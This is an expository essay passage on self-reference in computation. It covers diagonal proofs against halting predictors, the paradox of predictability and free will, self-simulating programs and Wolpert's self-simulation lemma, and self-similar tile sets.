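The 70-character quine is easy to predict because it does the same thing whatever anyone predicts. But a program that can obtain its own text can also run a predictor on that text and then do something other than what it predicts. Kleene's theorem, which guarantees that programs can describe themselves, therefore also implies a limit on prediction.

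### A program that runs its own predictor

Suppose someone offers us a program H that reads any program text and reports whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. To keep things simple, these programs take no input. We can then write the following program, Contrary, in the language of Double, with H included as a routine:

```
set x to the text of this program
set a to H(x)
if a is "stops", go to line 3
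stop
```

The first line is short for the instructions that Kleene's construction supplies. If H outputs "stops", Contrary repeats its third line forever. If H outputs "runs forever", Contrary reaches its fourth line and stops. If H never outputs anything, Contrary never gets past its second line. H is wrong in the first two cases and gives no answer in the third, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

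This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case which does the opposite of whatever a supposed universal method predicts. Fenner and course notes from the University of Waterloo use the same construction to show that no program can always tell whether a given machine will accept a given input. The proof also works without Kleene's theorem. Svozil describes a program A that reads the text of any program B, uses the predictor to check whether B will stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Running A on its own text then gives the contradiction. Contrary builds its own text, so it does not need to receive that text as input.

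Contrary's behavior is easy to work out once we know what H is. Suppose H outputs "stops" for every text. Its Contrary then runs forever. We could repair H by adding an exception for that text, but the repaired H is a different program with a different Contrary, which it gets wrong. So every predictor fails on some program. Some predictor is still right about any given program, because the program either stops or runs forever, and we can write one predictor that always outputs "stops" and another that always outputs "runs forever".

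Rice's theorem extends the result to other kinds of behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program text, whether the program has the property. The proof uses a program that tests itself for the property, then behaves like a program without it if the result is yes, and like a program with it if the result is no. Properties of the text, such as its length, are often easy to decide, which is why the 130-character program could add its own length to its input.

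Whether a program is a quine depends on its text as well as its output, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover this property, but the same argument works. If we had a program that could recognise quines, we could write another that obtains its own text, runs the recogniser on it, prints nothing if the result is "quine", and prints its own text if the result is "not a quine". The recogniser would be wrong either way. So although we can confirm that a program is a quine by running it, there is no general method for telling quines from other programs.

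### Predictors with a deadline

The question H was meant to answer, known as the halting problem, sets no time limit. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, points out that this is not what people usually mean by prediction. We can find out a program's state after a trillion steps by running it that long, and only questions about what it will *ever* do can be undecidable. But a diagonal argument also works when the prediction has a deadline.

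Suppose F is a program that predicts whether other programs will print 0 or 1, and that it always finishes within t steps. We can write a program that obtains its own text, runs F on it and prints the opposite of F's output. If it takes b steps to build its text and c steps to reverse the output, it finishes within

b + t + c

steps. Nothing here runs forever, and F is still wrong.

For example, let t be 1,000,000, b be 40,000 (as in the slower experiments with Moss's two-symbol language) and c be 10. The program then prints its digit within 1,040,010 steps. If an outside predictor needs two steps to carry out each of the program's steps, it can run the whole program in 2,080,020 steps and report the right digit. This slower predictor also has a contrary program, but that program needs enough time to run the predictor. A predictor is safe from a particular program only if the program can't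 obtain its prediction, either because the predictor needs more time or memory than the program has or for some other reason.

The contrary program can also set the deadline itself. Fenner uses this idea to show that no program S can read a program's text and always give a correct upper limit on how many inputs it accepts, even if S is only given programs that accept finitely many. Fenner's contrary program gives S its own text and runs S for as many steps as the input has symbols. If S finishes after 100 steps and gives the limit 7, for example, the contrary program accepts every input from 100 to 107 symbols long. There are at least eight of these, so S is wrong. If S never finishes, the contrary program accepts zero inputs, which is a finite number, so S should have given a limit.

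An outside predictor without a deadline has to decide how long to wait for a program to stop. Among the programs of a given length that eventually stop, one runs the longest. If we could calculate that time for every length, we could run any program slightly longer than the limit for its length and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never stop. That would solve the halting problem, so no program can calculate the limit for every length. Such limits grow quickly, as does a related one, the largest number of ones that a Turing machine can print on a blank tape before stopping. According to Svozil, this maximum is 1, 4, 6 and 13 for machines with one, two, three and four internal states, and has at least 45 digits for machines with eight.

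### Predicting oneself predicting

The philosopher Karl Popper made a different argument against self-prediction in two papers from 1950. Svozil explains in *Physical Unknowables* that Popper drew on Russell's paradox about Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel. Shandy writes about his life much more slowly than he lives it, so the more he writes, the further behind he falls. In Svozil's 1995 summary of Popper's version, predicting oneself completely requires predicting oneself predicting oneself completely, and so on without end.

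The regress argument also applies when a prediction takes the place of the map. Suppose a computer needs two steps to work out each step of its own run. After 100 steps it has worked out only the first 50, and after 1,000 only the first 500. If it needed just one step for each, it would keep level with itself but never get ahead. An immortal Shandy who spent a year writing about each day would eventually cover every day, finishing day 1 in year 1, day 2 in year 2 and so on, which is one of Dedekind's pairings. That doesn't help a predictor, which has to describe each step before it happens.

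Syrakos imagines a computer whose memory at every time t represents its own state at time 2t. Its state at 2t represents its state at 4t, which represents its state at 8t, and so on, so the memory at time t represents infinitely many future states. Syrakos concludes that this is impossible unless the computer is idle, because a finite memory can't hold infinite information.

But an infinite series of states doesn't always contain infinite information. For example, a counter might show 0 at the start, add 1 every second and return to 0 after 7. Doubling the number it shows, and subtracting 8 if the result is 8 or more, gives the number it will show when twice as much time has passed since the start. After 3 seconds it shows 3, so the rule gives 6, which it shows after 6 seconds. Applying the rule to 6 gives 4, which it shows after 12 seconds. This continues forever, although the counter has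 only three bits and never stops counting. Whoever reads the counter has to do the doubling, but the whole series fits into three bits because the states follow a pattern.

A program can also make a correct prediction about itself without predicting every step:

```
print "I will print 7"
set n to 1000000
take 1 from n
if n is not 0, go to line 3
print 7
```

The first line correctly predicts the event about two million steps in advance. It doesn't lead to a regress because it doesn't describe those steps. The programmer supplied this prediction, but a more elaborate program could derive it by examining its own text and finding that the loop doesn't affect the last line.

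The Tristram Shandy argument therefore assumes that the prediction must cover every step and that there are no shortcuts. The diagonal argument makes neither assumption, because it concerns a single yes-or-no question and H can use any method a program can carry out. It does assume that the program can run its predictor and reverse the result, which the program that prints 7 never does.

*Physical Unknowables* connects Shandy's problem with the question of whether a computer can process information faster than the universe does. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* proves that no computer can be sure of correctly predicting the future if the universe has room for a second copy of that computer. The same proof rules out a computer that is always right about the past, where falling behind can't be the reason because the events have already happened.

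Popper had other arguments. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, count three. Two hold that a predictor can't describe its own describing or store enough information about itself. The third relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which certain mathematical questions have no answer within a given system of rules. Popper argued that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer such a question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build the computer to display an error message whenever it received a mathematical question, and the message would be easy to predict. In their reading, Popper seems to admit that the arguments are not fully convincing.

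Syrakos also objects that "predict yourself" is not a well-defined task, because what the program will do depends on how we write it. Kleene's theorem gives this objection some support. For this task, the theorem's equation is e(y) = e(y), which every program satisfies, so it doesn't determine which program to write.

### When a correct announcement exists

A system can react to a prediction without making it false. Suppose that announcing the outcome p makes the system do f(p). The announcement is correct if f(p) = p, so a correct announcement exists only if some p has this property. Such a p is a fixed point of f, like the point on Royce's map that lies on its own image. If the only outcomes are 0 and 1, the system can respond in four ways:

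| Response | After announcing 0 | After announcing 1 | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agree | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | none |

Rummens and Cuypers call the third response "fatalist". A bank can respond this way if announcing that it will fail makes customers withdraw their money, while announcing that it is safe keeps them calm. Either announcement would be correct, so the predictor in effect chooses the outcome.

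If we pick one of the four responses at random, the chance of getting the one with no correct announcement is 1/4. With n outcomes, each announcement has n possible responses, and n − 1 of them make it false. If all responses are equally likely and independent of one another, the chance that every announcement is false is

((n − 1)/n)ⁿ.

The chance that no announcement is correct is about 0.30 for 3 outcomes, 0.35 for 10 and 0.37 for 100, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as the number of outcomes grows. The average number of correct announcements is exactly 1 for any number of outcomes n, because each of the n announcements has a 1/n chance of being correct.

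*Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* uses this formula in a theory of systems that model themselves. It calls an input "contrarian" if the system's response makes every possible self-prediction false, and concludes that at least a quarter of inputs are contrarian on average. It treats this as an irreducible gap in the self-knowledge of any sufficiently complex such system. But the formula gives an average over randomly chosen responses, and a real system's responses aren't random. If a system ignores announcements, f always gives the same outcome, so there is always a correct announcement. For example, we can predict where Jupiter will be because our calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit.

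Rummens and Cuypers make the opposite mistake when they call cases with a correct announcement exceptional. If the response to each possible announcement is chosen at random, at least one announcement is correct 75 per cent of the time with two outcomes, and more than 63 per cent of the time with any larger number.

Intermediate outcomes can also make a correct prediction possible. Suppose a lamp has a dimmer, and announcing a brightness of p per cent makes it shine at 100 − p per cent. Announcing 50 per cent is then correct. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one correct announcement on such a scale whenever the response changes without jumps. Finding one can be difficult when we must predict many quantities at once. *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* classes this task as PPAD-complete, which means that it is as hard as any in a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast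 general method.

The "reverse" response has no fixed point, even though Rogers's theorem guarantees one for every computable way of changing programs. These facts are compatible because programs can run forever. Fenner sets an exercise about a program that runs itself on an empty input, accepts if that run rejects, and rejects if that run accepts. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists. It never finishes, because each run starts another, so it never has a result to reverse. The equation holds because both sides run forever, but a predictor that must always give an answer can't satisfy it this way.

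### The dispute over determinism

The "reverse" response is the basis of the paradox of predictability. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the laws of nature and the present state of everything, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that it is easy to show that a device could act against any prediction of its behaviour that someone reveals to it. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes such a device with a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59 the predictor has to press a button of the colour that it expects to light up at noon, and the device then lights the other bulb. The predictor can know everything about the wiring and still be wrong. The paradox is how a predictor that knows the laws and the present state can be wrong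 if these fix the future. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the problem is worse than other philosophers have realised and that the existing solutions are inadequate.

Donald MacKay, one of the first to discuss the problem, supposed that the brain works like clockwork and that a computer can predict a person's choices. Learning of a prediction would change the person's brain, so a prediction that was correct beforehand might no longer be correct. MacKay concluded that a choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even in a deterministic universe. Rummens and Cuypers reply that MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would come true whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. This requirement is implausible, because learning of the prediction is one of the causes of what the person does.

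In 1965 Michael Scriven argued that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, even if nobody reveals the prediction, because a person with the same information and abilities as the predictor can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers accept that the predictor can't deduce the choice, but they deny that this shows the information doesn't determine it. They also note that the argument doesn't require a human chooser, since a computer can be programmed to output 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1.

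Rummens and Cuypers's own solution distinguishes predictors inside the universe from those outside it. Suppose the inside predictor can't find a correct answer and announces 0 by default. The device then does 1, and an observer outside the universe, whose predictions affect nothing inside it, could have predicted both events. The laws already fix what the inside predictor announces and what the device does, so requiring the two to match adds a condition that the laws may make impossible to meet. Rummens and Cuypers also fix the time of the announcement, because a fast predictor could otherwise wait until the device no longer had time to react, which would hardly count as prediction.

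Takács draws a much stronger conclusion. She defines "scientific determinism" as the view that a predictor inside the universe could in principle calculate every event in advance. She argues that self-prediction is impossible and that scientific determinism is therefore self-contradictory and false, whatever quantum mechanics implies. In her main example, adapted from MacKay, Peter uses a computer to predict his own decision and reads the result on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction rests on out-of-date information.

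But a prediction based on out-of-date information can still be correct. If Peter loves paella, reading that he will order it may change his brain without changing his order. The example shows that f(p) *can* differ from p, but not that it differs for every p. To get a contradiction, Takács has to assume that Peter is determined to defy the prediction, which makes Peter equivalent to the device with two bulbs.

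Takács also relies on Victor Gijsbers, who derives the paradox from the halting problem. Gijsbers argues that being outside the universe doesn't help a predictor if the system it predicts can run the same algorithm. This is correct as long as the system has time to run the algorithm before it acts. In the example with a deadline, the program had to print its digit by step 1,040,010, so it couldn't wait for the slower predictor.

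Syrakos denies that the paradox reveals anything about determinism. His simplest example is a program called `predict_me`, which asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", and then prints the opposite. Anyone who reads the code knows what it will do with either input, but nobody can type in the value that it will print. Syrakos compares this to solving x − 1 = 0 but having to report the answer by adding it to the right-hand side. The equation becomes x − 1 = p, where p is the reported answer. If p also has to equal x, then −1 = 0. The original equation has a solution, but the rule for reporting it makes the task impossible.

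Much of this dispute is about the word "determinism". If it means that earlier states and the laws fix later ones, Syrakos is right that the paradox doesn't refute it. Once we have chosen H, for example, whether Contrary stops or runs forever is fixed. If it means predictability from within, as Takács defines it, one counterpredictive device is enough to refute it, and her more general claim about self-prediction is unnecessary. But Syrakos goes too far in claiming that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. Even in a deterministic world, no machine can correctly announce what every other machine will do if some of them can react to the announcement.

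Being able to defy predictions is not enough for free will. `predict_me` defies them as well as any person, and nobody thinks it has free will. Takács thinks that refuting scientific determinism removes the greatest obstacle to free will, but Rummens and Cuypers say that being predictable doesn't make someone unfree. If you will probably help your neighbour repair a shed tomorrow, and see no good reason not to, a correct prediction that you will help doesn't take away your choice.

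Kurt Gödel also considered the problem, according to notes by Rudy Rucker that Calude and colleagues quote. Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act against it. He concluded that the theory exists but that "no mischievous person will learn it". His conclusion is stronger than necessary. By Kleene's theorem, a version of `predict_me` could print its complete text, including the lines that reverse the user's prediction, and still reverse the next prediction. A mischievous person could likewise learn the whole theory, but couldn't use it to announce their own next choice correctly.

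## Self-simulation: running a model of oneself

Instead of asking a predictor what it will do, a program could run its own text and see. Kleene's theorem makes this easy to arrange. The 90-character quine that we built by following the theorem's proof ended with `print(x)`, where x was the program's text. If we make it run the text instead, we get

```
x = 'x = "x = " + repr(x) + "; " + x; exec(x)'; x = "x = " + repr(x) + "; " + x; exec(x)
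```

This program has 88 characters. It builds a copy of its own text and gives it to Python's exec command, which runs it. The copy does the same, and so on. No level ever finishes, because each one waits for the level it started.

The regress returns here as an endless computation. The text is 88 characters long at every level, so no text contains a smaller copy of itself. But the list of unfinished levels keeps growing, and Python has to hold it in memory. By default, Python stops with an error after at most about a thousand levels. With unlimited memory, the program would run forever and print nothing.

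### What nested interpretation costs

A program that runs itself can finish if each level has less to do than the one before. The program that computed 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 finishes because each copy runs the next on a smaller number until the input is 0. But each copy also has to interpret the next copy's interpreter, which makes the program slow.

Suppose that building the text takes 1,000 steps, and that the interpreter needs 10 steps to carry out each step of another program. If we ignore the multiplications, the program takes 1,000 steps on input 0. On input 1, it takes 1,000 steps for the outer level and 10 × 1,000 for the level inside it, or 11,000 in total. It takes 1,000 + 10 × 11,000 = 111,000 steps on input 2, about 11 million on input 4, and about 11 trillion on input 10.

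Jones and his colleagues had expected the time to grow only in proportion to the input. They avoided the exponential growth by adding to the language an asterisk that stands for the text of the running program and a command that runs any program on any data. The interpreter carries out this command by calling itself directly, so it never has to interpret another interpreter. In our example, the input 10 would need eleven levels of 1,000 steps, each interpreted only once, or 110,000 steps in all.

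Jones calls this solution somewhat inelegant. It also runs every program through the interpreter, even those that never refer to themselves. Python's exec command works much the same way, so the deeper levels of the 88-character program run as fast as the first. That doesn't help it finish, because none of its levels has less to do than the one before.

### Simulating the first million steps

A program doesn't have to run itself to the end. Let Rerun be a program that builds its own text, uses an interpreter to carry out the first million steps of that text, prints the resulting state and stops. Kleene's theorem provides such a program, because "carry out the first million steps of x and print the state" is a computable task. With the same figures as before, Rerun takes

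1,000 + 10 × 1,000,000 = 10,001,000

steps before it prints. The state it prints is the one that Rerun itself was in at step 1,000,000.

The simulated copy of Rerun also builds its text and starts a simulation. It has used 1,000 of its million steps on the text, so it has 999,000 left, enough to simulate 99,900 steps of the next copy. This is how far each copy has got when Rerun finishes simulating:

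| Program | Step reached | What it is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 10,001,000 | about to print |
| First copy | 1,000,000 | simulating the second copy |
| Second copy | 99,900 | simulating the third copy |
| Third copy | 9,890 | simulating the fourth copy |
| Fourth copy | 889 | still building its text |

There is no fifth copy, because each copy takes time to start and then falls further behind the program simulating it. This means only finitely many copies can start in a million steps. That would be true even if the interpreter needed only one step for each simulated step, because each copy would still lose 1,000 steps at the start.

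The nesting also adds no steps. Everything the deeper copies do is part of the first copy's million steps, and Rerun simulates each of those only once, in 10 steps. The multiplication program was so slow because every level had to finish before the level above it could continue.

### A universe with a computer in it

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) applies the recursion theorem to a universe that contains a computer. The simulation hypothesis holds that our universe is a simulation running on somebody's computer. The Santa Fe Institute announced the paper's publication in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), which notes that most arguments about the hypothesis rest on intuition rather than clear definitions.

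Wolpert divides a universe into a computer, N, and its surroundings, W. The surroundings have finitely many possible states. The computer's memory is finite at any moment, but it can grow without limit, so N has infinitely many possible states. Time passes in steps, and chance plays no part. If the surroundings start in state w and the computer in state n, the *evolution function* g gives the state of both after t steps:

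g(t, w, n) = (wₜ, nₜ).

A very small universe of this kind could consist of a computer and a lamp that switches between on and off at every step. W then has two states.

The analysis uses two assumptions:

- The universe is computable. Some program takes t, w and n as input, always stops, and outputs g(t, w, n).
- The universe can contain a universal computer. For any program and any input on which that program stops, the universe has a starting state from which the program's output ends up in the computer's memory.

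Wolpert calls these the physical Church–Turing thesis and the reverse physical Church–Turing thesis, and doesn't claim that either is true of our universe. For self-simulation, the second assumption has to be stronger. The computer's memory must hold just the program at the start, and the starting state of the surroundings must be the input, which the computer then reads. (Taken literally, this is impossible, because finitely many states of W can't supply every possible input. But the proof needs only the inputs that W can supply.)

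One universe *simulates* another if the computer in the first can work out the future of the second. For any starting state of the second universe and any step t, the first must have a starting state from which its computer eventually holds a complete description of the second universe at step t and keeps it from then on.

If the first universe can contain a universal computer and the second is computable, the first can simulate the second. This is because some program computes the second universe's evolution function, and the computer in the first universe can run that program.

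### The case against simulation from within

This result does not rule out the two universes being the same one, in which case the computer has to simulate itself along with everything else. Wolpert gives several reasons to think this is impossible. The computer is only one part of the universe, so simulating the whole would seem to need more computing power than it has. The simulation would also include a copy of the computer, running a simulation that included another copy, and so on, so a computer of finite speed could apparently never finish. Even starting the simulation seems difficult, because we need to give the computer the universe's starting state, which includes the program we are still trying to write.

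A universal machine can't simulate its own run by taking that run as input. If the machine U receives its own text and some input w, it simulates U running on w. But the actual run is U running on the pair (U, w). To simulate that run, w would have to equal (U, w), so the full input would be the infinite string (U, (U, (U, ...))).

Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, treat the regress as conclusive. They hold that a "simulation from within", an exact simulation of our universe that includes the computer running it, "can logically be ruled out". One reason, their first computability constraint, is that the computer would have to support an endless series of simulations. Either it would run out of resources, or some simulation further down couldn't start the next one.

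Rerun is a counterexample to this argument as a general claim about computers. Its copies also try to simulate themselves, but the fourth never starts a fifth, because the million steps run out before it finishes building its own text.

### The self-simulation lemma

Wolpert's proof that a universe can simulate itself follows the same plan. Choose a number of steps, t. Let the task be to take a program x and a state w of the surroundings, and work out the whole universe at step t if it starts with x in the computer and w outside. In symbols,

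Q(x, w) = g(t, w, x).

This task is computable, by the first assumption. Kleene's theorem therefore gives a program e such that, for every w,

e(w) = g(t, w, e).

Suppose the universe starts with w outside the computer and e in it. By the second assumption, the computer reads w, runs e on it and ends with the output e(w) in its memory. By the equation, e(w) is the state of this same universe at step t. Wolpert calls this the self-simulation lemma.

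In the universe with the lamp, e is little more than Rerun. It builds its own text, reads whether the lamp is on, works out whether the lamp will be on at step t, and runs its own text for t steps with the lamp's starting state as input. Because e generates its text when it runs, the input doesn't become infinitely long, which removes the problem of getting started.

The lemma holds for every t, but each t has its own program e, so the program for step 2,000 differs from the one for step 1,000. An algorithm can build e from t and a program for g, so whoever builds it must have a complete set of the universe's laws. The computer must also obtain the exact state of everything around it. In Wolpert's example of a laptop with expandable memory, that includes the person using it.

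Wolpert argues that self-simulation leads to an infinite regress of copies, with each of us living in all of them. This doesn't follow for any single run, because a computer that simulates the universe step by step up to step t will have started only finitely many copies by then, as the table for Rerun shows. The series is endless only in the sense that it would go further for a larger t.

Some opponents of the simulation hypothesis argue that simulated computers must get weaker from level to level, so a chain of simulations has to end. Neukart and colleagues similarly expect each simulation to be less complex than the one above it, because the computer above limits its resources. Wolpert replies that the self-simulation lemma refutes the claim that the computers must get weaker. It does if "weaker" means able to run fewer kinds of program, since every copy of Rerun can run anything that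 Rerun can. But the copies get fewer and fewer steps, from a million for the first to 889 for the fourth. If a simulation has to finish by a deadline, having fewer steps is as serious a limit as being able to run fewer kinds of program.

### Why the answer comes late

Rerun finished computing its state at step 1,000,000 about nine million steps after reaching that state, too late for the result to be a prediction. Wolpert proves that a computer simulating its own universe up to step t always finishes after step t, provided that the computer's surroundings have more than one possible state.

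Suppose it finished by step t. It has to keep its answer, so at step t its memory holds a description of the whole universe at step t. That description consists of the state of the surroundings, wₜ, and the state of the memory, nₜ. If ⟨a, b⟩ is the string that describes a and b together, then

nₜ = ⟨wₜ, nₜ⟩.

The memory would have to contain itself and a description of the surroundings as well. If we replace nₜ on the right with the whole pair, we get ⟨wₜ, ⟨wₜ, nₜ⟩⟩, then ⟨wₜ, ⟨wₜ, ⟨wₜ, nₜ⟩⟩⟩, and so on without end. These are Royce's maps again, and no finite string can satisfy the equation, because the right-hand side is always longer than the left. (Wolpert's own proof is harder to follow, because it uses one symbol for both the starting program and the memory at step t.)

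The proof requires that the computer keep its answer and that the answer contain both parts written out in full. If we drop either requirement, the computer can sometimes describe the universe's future in advance, including its own.

Suppose the lamp is on at the start, so it will also be on at step 1,000. The computer could write "lamp on, memory blank" by step 50, then erase these words and stop by step 100. At step 1,000 the lamp would be on and the memory blank. Anyone who had copied the words at step 50 would have had a complete and correct prediction of the universe at step 1,000.

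Alternatively, the computer could write "on" at step 50 and stop, and we could read its memory by the rule "the lamp is in the state written here, and the memory is in the state you see". This gives the right state for both at step 1,000. Like the program that correctly predicted it would print 7, the computer succeeds because its later states are simple. It also helps that the lamp doesn't react to what the computer writes.

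Neukart and colleagues give a different argument that an exact simulation can't run ahead of the universe. Suppose the computer works out the universe's state at noon before noon arrives, and someone then asks it about one o'clock. They argue that the new work changes the computer, so its description of itself at noon will be wrong. But an exact simulation of noon would have included the question and the work it caused, since these are events in the universe too, so the argument doesn't prove that the computer must be wrong. Wolpert's proof does rule out an early answer, if the computer has to write it out in full and keep it. It also rules out a simulation that keeps exactly level with the universe, which Neukart and colleagues allow if their other constraints are set aside.

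A later target doesn't always mean a longer wait. Each target step t has its own program, so a simulation up to step 1,001 could finish before one up to step 1,000, as long as both finish after their targets. Wolpert leaves open how short the wait can be and how it grows with the size of the surroundings.

### Computers that wait and then copy

A computer can also meet Wolpert's definition in ways he describes as cheating. In the most blatant case, its memory stays blank until step t, and the computer then observes and records its surroundings. In the universe with the lamp, it waits until step 1,000 and writes "on". Because the memory was blank at step 1,000, "on" completely describes the universe at that step, but the computer has observed the lamp without simulating anything.

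We can prevent this by *shielding* the computer, which means that after some early step its surroundings no longer affect it. It then has to calculate the lamp's state. But it can still avoid simulating itself, as another of Wolpert's examples shows. Here is that example with the lamp as the surroundings and step 1,000 as the target:

| Time | Contents of memory |
|---|---|
| Near the start | 1000, on, 0 |
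| Step 1,000 | 1000, on, 1000 |
| Some steps later | 1000, on, 1000, r, on |

The computer stores the target and the lamp's starting state, then only counts. When the count reaches 1,000, it appends r, the current state of its internal machinery. It then calculates from the lamp's starting state that the lamp was on at step 1,000, and appends that too. The last line of the table is a complete description of the universe at step 1,000. The first three items are the contents of the memory at that step, r is the state of the machinery, and the last item is the state of the lamp. The computer didn't have to calculate the contents of its memory because it had left them in place.

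Counting isn't essential to this kind of self-simulation. Wolpert describes a shielded computer that works continuously, in rounds. It starts with the state of its surroundings in memory. In each round it adds the current state of its own machinery, then calculates and adds the state of its surroundings at that same moment. At the end of each round, its memory matches the whole universe as it was at the end of the previous round. The memory never includes the computer's state partway through a round, so Wolpert calls this a mild, partial form of cheating, which works for some moments but not all.

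If cheating is allowed, the self-simulation lemma proves much less than its name suggests. The definition requires only that the computer's memory hold the right contents at the end, which a computer can achieve without running any model of itself. When the computer doesn't affect its surroundings, the counting trick works for every t and doesn't need Kleene's theorem. The 24-character program satisfied Kleene's equation by a similar shortcut, because someone had typed in its length. Wolpert also considers requiring every state up to step t, but the counting computer could still meet that requirement by using a simple formula to list its earlier counts.

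The proof of the lemma also shows that e can compute g by any method, including simulating the universe step by step. A program that does this builds its own text and runs a model of the universe in which a copy of the program builds its text and starts its own model. Rerun does this too. Full self-simulation, in which the model includes its own running, is therefore possible as long as the result can come late.

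### A machine with a fixed memory

The memory also has to be able to grow. Suppose each level of Rerun needs 1,000 memory cells for its own text and working notes. At step 1,000,000 Rerun was running three copies, one inside another, so it was using about 4,000 cells. When it finishes, it has to hold that whole state plus another 1,000 cells for itself. The description fits because Rerun now has more memory in use than it had at the moment it is describing.

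A computer that is already using all of its memory can't do this. If it has eight switches and its surroundings are one lamp, a full description of both has nine independent items, and by the counting argument eight switches can't hold them, however long the computer waits.

A computer with spare memory can simulate itself for a while. If 300 of its 1,000 cells are in use at step t and the rest are blank, it can later record that state by writing out the contents of those 300 and adding "the rest were blank". But a running record of its states would eventually fill the memory. If one cell is in use at the start and each entry takes ten more, 1,000 cells have room for at most 99 entries.

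There is also a limit on t. Suppose a computer with a fixed memory and its surroundings together have K possible states. Within K steps they must return to an earlier state, and from then on they repeat the same series of states forever. So if the computer's memory ever settles on a final answer, it does so within K steps. If t is K or more, the computer would have to finish by step t, which Wolpert's proof shows it can't do, so no program exists for that t.

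The limit is too large to matter in practice. For a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, K has about 19 billion digits, even if we ignore the laptop's surroundings. Running out of space is a much more immediate problem.

Neukart and colleagues raise this problem for the universe as a whole. They estimate that it contains between 10⁷⁸ and 10⁸² particles, and a computer that represented every one of them exactly would need at least as many particles itself. The self-simulation lemma doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that memory can expand without using any of the surroundings. In a universe with a fixed number of particles, the extra memory would have to come from the surroundings. The description would then also have to cover what that memory contained at step t, which is easy if it was blank but not if it was full of other things.

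Wolpert sets such physical questions aside. The lemma concerns what is mathematically possible, and its "universe" can be a simplified portion of a real one. Neukart and colleagues also rely on quantum mechanics, including the no-cloning theorem, under which nothing can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. Wolpert considers only universes without quantum effects and leaves open whether that theorem rules out self-simulation in ours. The lemma is therefore an answer to the claim that nesting alone makes simulation from within impossible, but not to the claim that physics does.

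### Tiles that behave like their own blocks

If space is unlimited, exact self-simulation can continue through infinitely many levels at once. Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2018), in *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications*, construct an example from square tiles with coloured sides. There are finitely many kinds of tile and unlimited copies of each. The tiles must cover an infinite plane without being rotated, and sides that touch must have the same colour.

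A block of N by N correctly matched tiles can act as one large tile. Each side of the block has a row of N colours, and two blocks fit together if the rows that touch are the same. One set of tiles simulates another if three conditions hold:

- Each tile of the second set has its own block, made from tiles of the first.
- Two of these blocks fit together exactly when the tiles they stand for do.
- Every correct floor made from the first set divides into these blocks in exactly one way.

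A *self-similar* tile set simulates itself. Its blocks behave exactly like its tiles, so an N by N array of blocks forms a larger block that also behaves like a tile, and so on at every scale.

The third condition excludes a trivial case. Suppose the only tile is white on all four sides. Blocks of white tiles fit together just as single white tiles do, but we could draw the lines between the blocks anywhere. The white tile therefore meets the first two conditions without any real structure, much as the waiting computer met Wolpert's definition without simulating anything.

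Durand and colleagues first show how to simulate any set of tiles by building a computation into each block. Every tile's colours record its position in its block, which takes about N² kinds of tile. Some tiles act as wires and carry the colours of the block's four sides to an area in the middle. The tiles there record every step of a computation, with each row showing the memory one step after the row below it. The computation checks whether the four colours belong to a permitted tile. If they don't, it can't end in the required way, so no correctly matched block with those sides exists.

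A tile set built to carry out one particular checking program would depend on that program, so Durand and colleagues use a universal machine, whose program is a string of bits running through the computation area. Finally, they make the simulated tile set the same as the set that simulates it, so that the program in each block checks the rules for the tiles that carry it. Kleene's theorem is about programs rather than tiles, so they adapt the construction in its proof instead of applying the theorem directly. They compare the result to von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, although that machine releases its copy of itself without running it.

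Ollinger had already constructed a self-similar set of 104 tiles. Durand and colleagues' method produces much larger sets, but they can adapt it to other problems, such as designing tilings in which a few scattered errors do little harm.

Self-similar tiles can never form a repeating pattern. Suppose N is 100, and that shifting the whole floor 30,000 tiles to the right leaves the pattern unchanged. The floor can be divided into blocks in only one way, so the shift must move blocks onto blocks, a distance of 300 blocks. Blocks behave like tiles, so by the same reasoning it is also a shift of 3 larger blocks. Repeating the argument would require 3 to be a multiple of 100, which it isn't. Any other distance fails in the same way, because no whole number except zero can be divided evenly by 100 forever.

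Like Royce's England, the floor has a structure that repeats at infinitely many scales, which requires infinite space. But its blocks get larger at each level, each using 10,000 tiles to stand for one, whereas Royce's maps get smaller because each has to fit the whole country into a part of itself. No part of the floor has to represent something more detailed than itself, so the series can begin with ordinary tiles, which need nothing inside them. The series is endless only because the floor is infinite. A floor a million tiles wide has room only for blocks that are 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 tiles wide.

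## From self-description to self-knowledge

A program can print its own text, measure it, compare it with other texts and run it. Some computer scientists call this self-awareness or self-knowledge. In course notes, Fenner says that Kleene's theorem refutes an early, naive objection to artificial intelligence, that machines can't act like humans because machines, unlike humans, aren't self-aware. Fenner replies that machines "actually can be made self-aware".

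John Case's *Machine Self-Reference* suggests that the theorem may have profound philosophical importance as a model of "perfect (low-level) self knowledge". The robot at the mirror could use this knowledge for any task a program can carry out. To show what such knowledge is good for, Case cites Royer's result that self-reference and if-then-else together yield every control structure, which he sums up as "self-knowing and decision-branching are complementary".

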